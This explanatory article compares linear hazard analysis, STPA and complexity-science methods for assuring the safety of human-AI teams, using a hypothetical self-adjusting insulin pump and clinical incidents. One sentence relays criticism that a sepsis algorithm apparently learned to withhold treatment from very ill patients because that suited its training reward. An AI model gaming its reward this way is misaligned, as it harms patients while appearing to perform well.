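# Safety assurance for human-AI teams: linear hazard analysis, systems-theoretic analysis and complexity science compared

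## What does it mean to assure the safety of a human-AI team?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions jointly determine an outcome. Examples include a radiologist reading scans with an image classifier, and an ambulance call handler working with software that checks calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Assuring the safety of the team means giving good reasons, before and during its use, to believe that it will not cause unacceptable harm.

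The methods for assuring safety come mostly from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, where engineers have long had to anticipate accidents. Most of the tools are 50 to 70 years old, according to MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Their designers were thinking of machines whose parts break. A team of clinicians and software can do harm even when every part works, and safety researchers disagree about how to identify that kind of harm in advance.

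### The basic terms

A loss is an outcome the stakeholders refuse to accept, such as injury to a patient. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Both definitions follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant. If the plant releases radioactive material, whether anyone dies depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers can influence the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A broken brake or a distracted operator is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and analysts who include such causes in their list of hazards too early tend to overlook less obvious causes.

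Hazards can also arise when nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

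Risk is conventionally defined by the probability of a harmful event and its severity. Leveson proposes defining it instead by the strength of the controls that keep a system within its safety constraints. This avoids the need for failure rates that nobody has, such as the rate for a nurse working with a pump that no ward has used yet. The drawback is that the strength of a control has no natural unit, and a hospital that can afford only one of two precautions may still want to know how often it would need each.

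Hazard analysis looks for hazards and the ways they could arise. Safety assurance is the broader work of building justified confidence in a system. It usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case can be no better than the hazard analysis behind it, because it cannot address hazards that nobody has identified. Leveson warns that assurance becomes a formality when it starts after the design is finished, because by then there is very strong pressure not to find a serious problem. Her example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report concluded that the assurance work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for features that might be unsafe.

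### Why an accurate model does not make a safe team

Accuracy, in its simplest form, is the share of test cases in which a model gives the right answer. A good average can hide a hazard to one group of patients, as happened with an algorithm for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers found that mortality was lower on average when clinicians' decisions matched the algorithm's suggestions. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, relay the later criticism that the algorithm had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients, which suited its training reward but would be unacceptable on a ward. Accuracy can also drop when the cases change. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, describe a tool for classifying skin lesions that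 outperformed clinicians on images like those in its training data but did significantly worse on other images.

Even if a model is accurate on the patients it will meet, the team's safety still depends on what people do with its output. For example, suppose a model errs in 2 cases out of 100 and the clinician catches nine errors in ten. Then 2 errors in every 1,000 cases reach a patient. If the clinician comes to trust the model and catches only half of its errors, the figure rises to 10 in 1,000, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. Sujan and colleagues note that reliability figures alone do not predict what a clinician will do when the output is wrong. The calculation also leaves out cases in which the model is right but something else causes harm.

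Evidence from real teams fits this picture, though it often leaves the reasons unclear. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, describes Danish researchers' tests of software that recognises cardiac arrest during emergency calls. In a retrospective study, the software was better and faster than the human operators. In a later prospective study, it was again better, but operators who had its support did not improve significantly. That study measured only outcomes, so the reason is unknown. The protocol suggests that too many false alarms may have made operators lose confidence in the software, or that the operators were already so good that they had little room to improve.

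Members of the public run into a different problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with a large language model or another source of help. Such models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. But in a subset of 30 conversations, the researchers found that people gave the models incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading information back. They concluded, according to the journal's press release on Nature Asia (2026), that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict the difficulties of pairing models with people. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for what the user has left out, but that has to be tested with people using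 the models, because exam scores don't measure it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 empirical studies, found that most reported benefits from AI assistance. However, researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients or to the service. They often discussed patient safety but rarely tested it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other in sequence. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore have teams of different quality.

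Assurance practice has been slow to reflect this. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and autonomous technology, in fields from health care to mining, and found only one that had used a method for understanding the wider work system around the technology. That count is strict, since the 22 include an infusion pump project that also studied the clinical system. Even on a more generous count, most of the projects looked mainly at the machine.

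### Emergence, feedback and adaptation

Three ideas recur in the debate about what to look at instead.

An emergent property of a system comes from interactions among its parts and cannot be found by examining any part alone. For example, every monitor on a hospital ward may sound its alarm when it should, but together they may sound so often that nurses stop responding.

Feedback is information about the state of a process that returns to whoever or whatever controls it. HSSIB, England's health safety investigation body, examined a case in which the wrong flush fluid contaminated a patient's blood samples with glucose. Clinicians responded to the high readings by giving insulin for about eight hours, until the patient's blood sugar was below the recommended limit.

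Adaptation is how people and organisations change what they do to suit their conditions. Sujan and colleagues found that intensive care nurses sometimes gave a drug before it was prescribed and then chased the doctor for a prescription, depending on the drug, the urgency and whether the doctor was free.

These ideas belong to two bodies of theory that are easy to confuse because both emphasize emergence. Systems theory, as used in engineering, developed after the Second World War, and engineers first applied it to missile and early-warning systems. In this theory, a controller acts on a process, feedback shows the effect, and safety means keeping the process within limits. Complexity science came later and is about variability and adaptation. Its researchers start from the fact that people constantly adjust to shortages, interruptions and conflicting demands, and they study how these adjustments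 affect one another.

Leveson and Thomas insist on separating complexity theory from basic systems theory. They argue that complexity theory explains behaviour common in nature and in social organisations, while basic systems theory is enough for engineering, including the engineering of organisations. Sujan and colleagues lean the other way. The nurse who gives the drug early is breaking the protocol, but she is also keeping the unit running, so they want to know how a new machine will affect her ability to adapt. A control engineer could reply that a safe system ought to prevent undocumented doses. Either view can be right about the same nurse, depending on the night, which is partly why the choice of method matters.

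### Three families of method

Linear hazard analysis splits a system into parts or steps and traces the chains that lead from a failure to its harmful effect. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each step can fail, then score and rank the failures. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A bow-tie diagram places a hazard between its causes and consequences and shows the barriers on each side. SHERPA analyses possible human errors task by task. Critics call these methods "linear", and their users could fairly object that a fault tree has branches. Leveson and Thomas reply that the branches only combine several chains in one diagram.

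Leveson built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on STAMP, her accident model based on systems theory. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control and not only from component failure. Analysts using STPA draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including both people and software. For each control action, they ask when giving or withholding it would lead to a hazard, and then why that might happen.

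The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, comes from complexity science. Analysts describe the activities that make up a piece of work as people actually carry it out, and note how each one normally varies. They then look for ways these ordinary variations could combine to produce an unexpected outcome, even if no single activity goes wrong.

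### The insulin pump scenario

A single hospital scenario is enough to compare the three families. Its setting comes from the SAM project, a study of intravenous medication in intensive care in which human factors specialists and NHS Digital worked with clinicians from Royal Derby Hospital in England. The project used both FRAM and SHERPA, according to its University of York page. The reason for wanting more automation is medication error. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate of as many as 237 million errors a year in England, causing more than 700 deaths. They graded infusion pumps from level 0 to level 5, using a scale modelled on the car industry's for self-driving. The pump in the scenario is at level 5, whereas today's smart pumps, which can check the identity of the drug and the patient, are at level 2.

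The patient is 68, with type 2 diabetes and sepsis following pneumonia. A doctor prescribes insulin to bring down the patient's high blood sugar. Barcodes identify the patient, the nurse, the prescription and the syringe, and if everything matches, the pump programmes itself and starts without further human confirmation. A device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously. The pump uses the readings to learn how much insulin this patient needs, and it adjusts the rate in advance, within limits that it selects at the start. The nurse no longer sets the rate, but supervises the pump and takes over when it cannot handle a situation.

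That much comes from the study. The accident that follows is constructed for illustration:

1. The patient is receiving liquid feed through a tube. Staff pause the feed for a scan, as the scan protocol requires.
2. The insulin pump has no connection to the feed pump. No procedure asks anyone to enter the pause into the insulin pump, and nobody does.
3. Insulin continues at a rate that the pump learned while the patient was taking in carbohydrate. As the readings fall, the pump lowers the rate, but only as far as its lower limit, which presumes a running feed.
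4. The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low.

The doctor prescribed correctly, the nurse supervised as trained, and the staff followed the protocol. The sensor gave accurate readings, and both pumps worked to specification.

Much the same thing happens without AI. *It's More Than Counting Carbs, It's Communication and Coordination* (2012), an alert from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, describes a patient with diabetes whose glucose dropped to 26 mg/dL (about 1.4 mmol/l) after staff stopped the tube feed for a CT scan but did not stop the insulin. In *9.3 Glycaemic control in critical illness* (2024), the UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine encourages a target of 7.5 to 10 mmol/l and states that any patient on intravenous insulin must also be receiving carbohydrate. ECRI listed inconsistent communication about orders and a lack of notification about the change in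 feeding among the main factors contributing to the incident.

Opportunities for the mistake are common. *Interruption of enteral nutrition in the intensive care unit*, a review of 100 patients in one unit, reported 567 interruptions of tube feeding, lasting a median of five and a half hours. In *Prospective examination of glycaemic control in patients with insulin requiring diabetes*, a small hospital study, interrupted feeds caused 29% of the low blood sugar episodes among patients on continuous feeding.

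The level 5 pump is still a projection. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, report that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to the electronic health record. But a less advanced system has been in bedside use for years. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, tested a computer-assisted insulin pump on 40 patients in Graz and Zurich. In that system, the feed pumps reported changes in feeding to the insulin algorithm, but one patient still had severely low glucose. The device had advised a steady insulin rate and another measurement in four hours. After 90 minutes an uneasy nurse measured the patient's glucose anyway and found that it had dropped from 6.5 to 4.5 mmol/l, but did not enter the reading. The insulin continued, and when the scheduled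 measurement was taken, the glucose was 2.1 mmol/l. The patient's feeding had not changed in any relevant way, so the link to the feed pumps could not have helped.

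## How do linear hazard analyses work, and what do they assume?

Depending on the method, a linear analysis starts from a step in the work, an accident the analysts want to prevent, or a departure from the intended design. The starting point strongly influences what analysts notice, as the insulin pump scenario shows.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is one of the oldest hazard analysis methods. Hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s, about thirty years after the US Department of Defense began using methods of this kind. It is still the usual choice in some specialties. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* that 75% of 62 radiotherapy studies had used it.

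A team from several professions first chooses a risky process and draws a flowchart of its steps, called a process map. With many current pumps, one step is for a nurse to retrieve the patient's blood sugar reading and manage the insulin dose every hour, because the patient's record and the pump do not exchange data (Medical Xpress, 2021). The level 5 pump does this by itself, so its map is shorter: prescribe, prepare the syringe, scan the barcodes, measure blood sugar, adjust the rate, supervise the pump.

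The team then lists the ways each step could fail, called failure modes, and notes the causes and effects of each one. Next it gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen, and severity (S) is how much harm it could do. A high detectability (D) score means, confusingly, that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The product of the three, O × S × D, is the risk priority number (RPN). The team recommends changes to address the failures with the highest RPNs.

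Here are three rows for the insulin pump, with illustrative scores:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the syringe | The insulin is stronger than the label states | The pump delivers an overdose and blood sugar falls dangerously | 3 | 9 | 4 | 108 |
| Measure blood sugar | The sensor reads slightly low | The pump gives too little insulin and blood sugar stays above target for some hours | 6 | 3 | 6 | 108 |
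| Supervise the pump | The nurse measures blood sugar by hand but does not enter the result | The pump keeps to its old rate while blood sugar falls | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |

The last row resembles the severe episode in the trial by Amrein and colleagues, in which a nurse did not enter a falling reading. It has the highest RPN, so the team would address it first. If the bedside meter sent its readings straight to the pump, occurrence might fall from 4 to 1 and the RPN from 252 to 63.

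### Problems with the risk priority number

The first two rows both score 108, although the overdose could kill the patient and the sensor error would cause a few hours of raised blood sugar. If the team rates the severity of the sensor error as 4 instead of 3, its RPN rises to 144 and it outranks the overdose. Raising the severity of the overdose by one point adds only 12.

The scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined the work of two hospital teams in England, whose occurrence scale illustrates the problem. A score of 5 meant one failure every six months, 8 meant one a month, and 9 meant one every three or four days. If the other scores stay the same, moving from 5 to 8 raises the risk priority number (RPN)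 by 60% for a failure that is six times as frequent, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by only 12.5% for one that is about nine times as frequent.

Shebl and colleagues also draw on an engineering critique, Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 values are possible, and the second highest is 900. The value 72, for example, can come from 24 different combinations of scores, which may call for quite different precautions.

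*Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in children's hospital care, reports scores from a study of continuous drug infusions: 314 for preparing the infusion, 269 for programming the pump and 234 for calculating the dose. None of these is the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they must be averages or sums of some kind. A reader cannot tell from them whether the raters agreed on a middling score or split between high and low ones.

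Many teams try to correct the ranking by flagging every severe failure, whatever its RPN. Hindmarsh and colleagues' tables include a Japanese analysis of MRI-guided radiotherapy that flagged 49 failure modes as high-risk, 31 for their RPN and 28 for their severity, with 10 meeting both criteria. The RPN alone would have missed 18 of the 28 severe ones. The cut-off for a high RPN is also arbitrary, and ranged from 20 to 300 across the radiotherapy studies. The US Veterans Administration's version of FMEA uses four-point scales, and its teams consider detectability only if a decision tree shows that a failure needs further action.

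Shebl and colleagues would go further. They see value in a team sharing its experience of what can go wrong, but no need to score potential failures numerically. A hospital with a limited budget still has to rank its problems. Treating severe failures as a separate group and debating their order openly at least avoids giving unequal failures the same score of 108.

A ranking also can't include a failure that nobody listed. The two English teams had analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and their maps of the process matched what a researcher saw on the wards. But when Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists of failures with 22 incidents reported in the same hospitals, the lists covered the type of failure in only 13. Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

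Incident databases capture only a small share of what goes wrong, which may explain why the teams' frequency scores bore little relation to the reports. Underreporting does not explain why the teams missed omitted steps, because staff had reported those. The teams may have missed them because people who walk through a process step by step think about how each step could go wrong and forget that it might not happen. Researchers also doubt that two teams would produce the same list of failures.

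### Fault trees and bow-ties

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Analysts write the event at the top of the page and connect the causes to it through gates. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do.

Suppose the top event is that the pump gives too much insulin and nobody intervenes. Two possible causes of the overdose are a syringe of insulin that is too concentrated (A) and a sensor that reads too high (B). An OR gate joins them, since either is enough. An AND gate joins the result to a third event, that the nurse notices nothing wrong (C). The tree is therefore (A or B) and C, which is the same as (A and C) or (B and C). Each of these pairs is a minimal cut set, meaning a combination of causes that is enough to produce the top event but would not be if any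 one of them were removed.

Even without probabilities, the cut sets show that every path to the accident involves the nurse, because event C is in both. With probabilities, analysts can also estimate how likely the accident is. Suppose A happens in 1 infusion in 1,000, B in 2 in 1,000, and C in 1 case in 10. The probability of the top event is then about (0.001 + 0.002) × 0.1, or 3 in 10,000 infusions. Halving the probability of C would halve the risk, whereas halving that of A would reduce it by only a sixth.

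Fault trees became a standard tool of the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Fault tree handbook* two years later. NASA was slower to adopt them. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

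Hospitals have a different problem, since few have counted the events that would go into a fault tree. Two radiotherapy teams, one in Canada and one in Turkey, built fault trees without an FMEA and took their probabilities from expert judgement. The calculation works the same way with guesses as with measurements, so readers have to check where each number came from.

A bow-tie diagram combines the backward view with a forward one. Analysts put the hazard in the middle, such as the pump giving more insulin than the patient needs. They draw the causes on the left and the possible consequences on the right, from a brief dip in blood sugar to brain injury. They then mark the barriers on each line. On the left, a barcode check might catch the wrong syringe, and on the right, a low-glucose alarm might limit the harm. The diagram fits on one page, and a ward manager can use it to ask who maintains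 each barrier. However, it shows little about how the barriers affect one another. If the alarm and the pump take their readings from the same sensor, one fault can make both fail, but the diagram shows them as separate.

### HAZOP and SHERPA

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the intended design. The method comes from the chemical industry, and Primatech's *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018) describes it as the most commonly used process hazard analysis method in the world. The IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international standard for it.

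The team divides the system into nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel, and states the design intent of each. For the line from the syringe to the vein, the intent is that insulin flows at the rate the pump has calculated. The team then combines guidewords such as No, More and Less with parameters such as flow or pressure to get deviations like "no flow" and "more flow". For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. "No flow" might come from a blocked line or an empty syringe, and "more flow" from a faulty pump motor. The result is a table of deviations, with recommendations where the safeguards look weak. Primatech warns that practitioners commonly make mistakes in generating the deviations, even though the scheme looks mechanical.

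Leveson and Thomas group HAZOP with the methods that trace chains of events, but they point out that it starts from a deviation rather than a failure. This is an advantage for human-AI teams because a deviation such as "no flow" covers both a broken part and someone pausing the flow for a good reason.

SHERPA analyses the errors people can make in a task. It dates from the 1980s nuclear industry and is one of many techniques for analysing human reliability, of which Britain's Health and Safety Executive once counted 79. The analyst breaks a goal down into tasks and sub-tasks, classifies each step as an action, a check, the retrieval of information, a communication or a selection, and compares it with a fixed list of errors for that type. An action, for instance, can be late, too long, on the wrong object or missing. For each credible error, the analyst records the consequences, the conditions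 that make it more likely, and possible improvements.

In *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2024) used SHERPA to analyse how a 54-bed emergency unit in England cares for patients who deteriorate after surgery. One analyst worked with three clinicians from the unit and one from outside. One row of their table describes a nurse not taking a patient's vital signs, or taking them very late, which delays help. The row lists workload, staffing and missing equipment as the conditions behind this error, and the suggested improvements are adequate staffing and equipment. The participants saw the same conditions recur in the table, which pointed to problems on the ward rather than careless individuals.

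In another row, a nurse gives a doctor the details of the wrong patient. The analysis relies on the doctor to notice the mistake when looking up the record and discussing it with the nurse. The doctor may well notice, but this assumes that the check works even though the nurse has already pointed the doctor to the wrong record.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can study the parts of a system separately and then combine the results only if certain assumptions hold. The parts must operate independently, and each must behave the same way alone as it does in the whole. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to examine interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems and still hold for some properties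 of modern ones. The insulin pump fits several of these assumptions poorly. Its readings determine the dose and the dose changes the next reading, which is a feedback loop. The nurse's vigilance also depends on how the pump has been behaving.

Suppose an AI system's recommendations are wrong in 4% of cases, and a clinician who reviews them misses 10% of errors. An AND gate that treats the two failures as independent multiplies these figures (0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004), so 0.4% of recommendations, or 40 in 10,000, are wrong and get through. If the failures are not independent, the actual rate could be very different.

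That multiplication is valid only if the reviewer is as good at catching this AI system's errors as at catching errors in general. The correct second figure is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer misses. If that share is 60%, then 2.4% of recommendations are wrong and get through, or 240 in 10,000, which is six times the earlier estimate.

The gap could come from automation bias, which researchers have measured in clinicians, but it can arise even if the reviewer doesn't trust the AI at all. For example, suppose one case in ten is hard, and the AI makes all of its errors in those cases, getting 40% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 4%. Suppose the reviewer misses 60% of errors in hard cases and about 4% in the rest. If a hospital tests the reviewer by planting errors at random across all cases, it will correctly find a miss rate of about 10%. In use, however, all the errors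 are in hard cases, so the reviewer misses 60% of them. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the measured miss rate predicts undetected errors in about 0.4% of cases, but the actual figure is 2.4%, even though both measurements were accurate.

Risk analysts have had ways to model dependence between component failures for decades, but critics sometimes conclude that probabilistic methods cannot handle it. For example, a presentation from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, makes too strong a claim when it lists among the limitations of probabilistic risk assessment that component failures must be independent.

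The best known is part of THERP, a 1983 technique for estimating human error in nuclear plants. The analyst starts with the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it. If the previous task failed, the analyst raises that probability part of the way towards certainty, by an amount that depends on how closely the two tasks are linked. With a basic probability k and a degree of dependence a, the new probability is a + (1 − a)k. THERP's designers had successive human actions in mind, but the formula works equally well for an AI recommendation followed by a human review. With the figures above, it gives:

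| Dependence | Value of a | Reviewer misses | Wrong recommendations that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 0.58% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 0.91% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 2.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 4% |

The choice of level can change the answer by up to a factor of ten, so it needs good evidence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the values of *a* never had a documented basis. The original handbook recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

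Yang and Park show how to estimate *a* from the number of trials in which the first task failed and the number in which both failed. They tried this with students operating a simulated nuclear plant and obtained values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and no pair had more than two trials in which both actions failed. One of the 100% values came from a single trial. The basic error probability came from another method rather than from the experiment.

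A hospital could collect the same counts for a human-AI team. If the reviewer had missed 30 of 50 AI errors, the miss rate would be 60% and the value of a would be about 56%, slightly above THERP's "high" level. But at an error rate of 4%, finding 50 errors takes about 1,250 cases with known right answers, and the miss rate would still be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. If the AI improves, the next 50 errors will take longer to find, and the reviewer may have changed by then.

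The NRC has since published a more detailed approach. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the situation for the person who acts next, and recalculates the probability of the second failure under the new conditions. In the fault tree above, for example, a sensor that reads too high also makes the nurse less likely to notice a problem, because she is looking at the same reading. This approach better explains why the failures are linked, but someone still has to estimate the size of the effect.

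Common-cause models cover a single event that disables several things at once. The glucose flush in the case HSSIB investigated was such an event. A second blood sample from the same line would have seemed to confirm that the patient needed insulin. Nobody identified the wrong fluid until the next day, when the nurse taking over did the morning safety checks.

Suppose each of two blood sugar readings has a 1% chance of being badly wrong. If they are independent, both will be wrong 1 time in 10,000. If one wrong reading in ten comes from a cause that affects both, the figure rises to about 11 in 10,000. To estimate that share, a hospital needs records of how often readings went wrong together, and why. It must also have thought of the shared cause, which is easier here because ICU Management & Practice (2022) describes the mix-up between glucose and saline as a recurrent error in intensive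 care.

The same article describes an interaction that none of these models represents well. When two people check a drug before giving it, the second checker sometimes dissuades the first from acting on an error the first had spotted. In an AND gate, however, an extra checker can only reduce the calculated risk.

### Where the methods work well

Linear methods are still useful because parts still break, and in large numbers. IVTeam's *Principles of infusion pump safety* reproduces an abstract from a large US health care system that recorded 112,875 alarms for blockages above the pump in 389,604 infusion starts over six months. The organisation's investigation prompted a national recall. With counts like these, analysts can base occurrence scores on data rather than impressions and calculate meaningful probabilities from a fault tree. Regulators' reports are another source of data. In *A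 Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019) developed a way to classify the hazards in adverse event data on pumps.

The methods also produce a record that an outsider can check to see that every step or component has a row and every serious failure has a response. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes an analysis kept entirely in spreadsheets so that people without technical training could audit it. Such a record matters for a safety case because readers have to be able to follow the evidence.

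Working through the table row by row can miss the combined effect of the remedies. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the precautions radiotherapy teams recommended tended to add to the department's workload. Each extra check may be sensible for the failure it addresses, but in the surgical unit that Sujan and colleagues studied, workload was one of the conditions that made errors more likely. A long list of extra checks could therefore make the failures in other rows more likely.

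### The paused feed

In the hypothetical accident, staff pause the patient's feed for a scan and the pump keeps giving insulin. Whether an FMEA team would anticipate this depends on its process map. A map that runs from the prescription to the adjustment of the insulin rate does not include feeding. A team that maps the scan would include the pause, but as a correct step, so the failure it would list is forgetting to pause the feed.

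If the map links feeding to the pump, it is easy to write down the hazard that staff pause the feed and the pump receives no information about the pause. Interruptions are so common that occurrence might score 9. With a severity of 9 and a detectability of 6, the RPN would be 486, almost twice the highest in the table above.

A diabetes nurse or a dietitian would probably draw that link, though a group of pump engineers might not. *Electronic Health Record–Based Decision-Making Support in Inpatient Diabetes Management* names changes or interruptions in nutrition as one of the main causes of low blood sugar in hospital. The clinicians could also improve the row by splitting it into planned and unplanned interruptions, because staff can reduce insulin before a scheduled scan but not before a feeding tube slips out. *Evidence summary for optimal glycemic variability management during enteral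 nutrition* describes reducing insulin before an interruption as a key step in preventing low blood sugar, but notes that the evidence does not clearly separate planned interruptions from unplanned ones.

The other methods depend on the same boundary in different ways. A HAZOP would identify the problem by considering "no flow" in the feeding line, provided that the line is one of the nodes. SHERPA has an error type for information that is not communicated, but no procedure in the scenario requires anyone to pass the information to the pump, so a task analysis based on the procedures would not include that step.

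A fault tree perhaps has the best chance of finding this hazard. Its analysts start from low blood sugar, and anyone who knows the physiology will consider food as well as insulin. They would then have to include the feed pause, which is not a failure, but fault trees allow such events. An AND gate would join "feed paused" to "pump not informed". Since nobody ever informs the pump, the second event is practically certain, so an ordinary pause is enough to create the hazard.

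Leveson and Thomas maintain that analysing the parts separately cannot identify accidents caused by flaws in the design of the whole system. The paused feed example suggests that this claim is too strong, because a well-chosen team could include the hazard in an ordinary table. But the procedure gives the team little help in deciding what to put on the map. Even if the team adds a row for the paused feed, the only result may be a reminder for the nurse, although part of the danger comes from the pump's lower limit, which is based on the assumption that the feed is running. To find that problem, someone has to ask what assumptions about the patient are built into the pump, and an FMEA table has no column for them.

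## How does STPA analyse a clinician and an AI system as one control system?

Assumptions like those built into the insulin pump are central to STPA. Analysts treat both the nurse and the pump as controllers that act on information about the patient. They then look for situations where an action that fits a controller's information would be wrong for the patient.

### Accidents as a loss of control

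In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson wanted STAMP, the model behind STPA, to go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors in an accident, including social and organisational ones. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, where controls include mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulations and insurance contracts.

Leveson illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over time and nobody had repeated the tests. The two substances reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped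 the gas. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose too quickly for the relief devices and the reactor exploded. Every physical safety device had worked as designed until the vessels burst.

Whether this accident happened "without failure" depends on what counts as a failure. Somebody failed to retest the catalyst, and operators without the necessary experience had written the restart instructions. Leveson makes the narrower claim that components can meet their specifications and still interact unsafely. That claim is hard to dispute, and it matters in practice because more reliable valves would not have prevented the explosion. An engineer could call the design itself a failure, but would still have no failure rate for an assumption that used to be true.

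### Step one: losses and hazards

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out why those actions might occur. The following is a small example analysis of the level 5 insulin pump.

The stakeholders first list the losses they refuse to accept. This section needs only one, death or injury of the patient (L-1), but the list can go well beyond injury. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) includes burnout among clinicians.

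For hazards, Leveson and Thomas recommend a fixed pattern that names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to:

- **H-1:** The patient receives more insulin than their current condition requires [L-1].
- **H-2:** The patient receives less insulin than their current condition requires [L-1].

Neither hazard refers to a component. A mislabelled syringe, a faulty sensor and a paused feed can all lead to H-1, but the analysts do not have to identify these causes yet. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", because it hides the condition the analysts need to specify.

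Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the patient must not receive more insulin than their current condition requires". They can also add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if the patient receives too much insulin, the team must detect it and act before the patient is injured".

### Step two: the control structure

In the diagram of the insulin pump's control structure, control actions go down and feedback goes up. The doctor, at the top, prescribes insulin and receives reports from the nurse. The nurse can start the pump, stop it or take over from it, and sees its readings and alarms. The pump sets the insulin rate and receives blood sugar readings from the sensor. The nurse also starts and pauses the feed pump, which affects the same patient by a separate route.

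Analysts can work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas do this for an aircraft's brake computer. To prevent skids, the computer needs to represent whether the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. The representation is the computer's process model. A person's process model consists of beliefs, while a machine's may consist of stored values. The same exercise for the insulin pump looks like this:

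| Responsibility of the pump | What its process model must include | Feedback it needs | In the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct high or low blood sugar | Current blood sugar and its direction | Sensor readings | Yes |
| Adjust the rate in advance | Carbohydrate the patient is taking in | State of the feed | No |
| Keep the rate within limits | Whether the conditions behind the limits still hold | State of the feed, changes in treatment | No |

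The last two rows reveal the missing feedback path before anyone has asked how the pump could go wrong.

They do so only because someone wrote "carbohydrate" in the second column. A group of pump engineers might have written "blood sugar" throughout and concluded that the pump had all the feedback it needed, the same mistake an FMEA team makes when it leaves feeding off the process map. STPA gives the engineers a better prompt, since asking what information the pump needs to choose a rate leads more directly to food than asking how the step "adjust the rate" could fail, but someone who knows the physiology still has to supply the answer.

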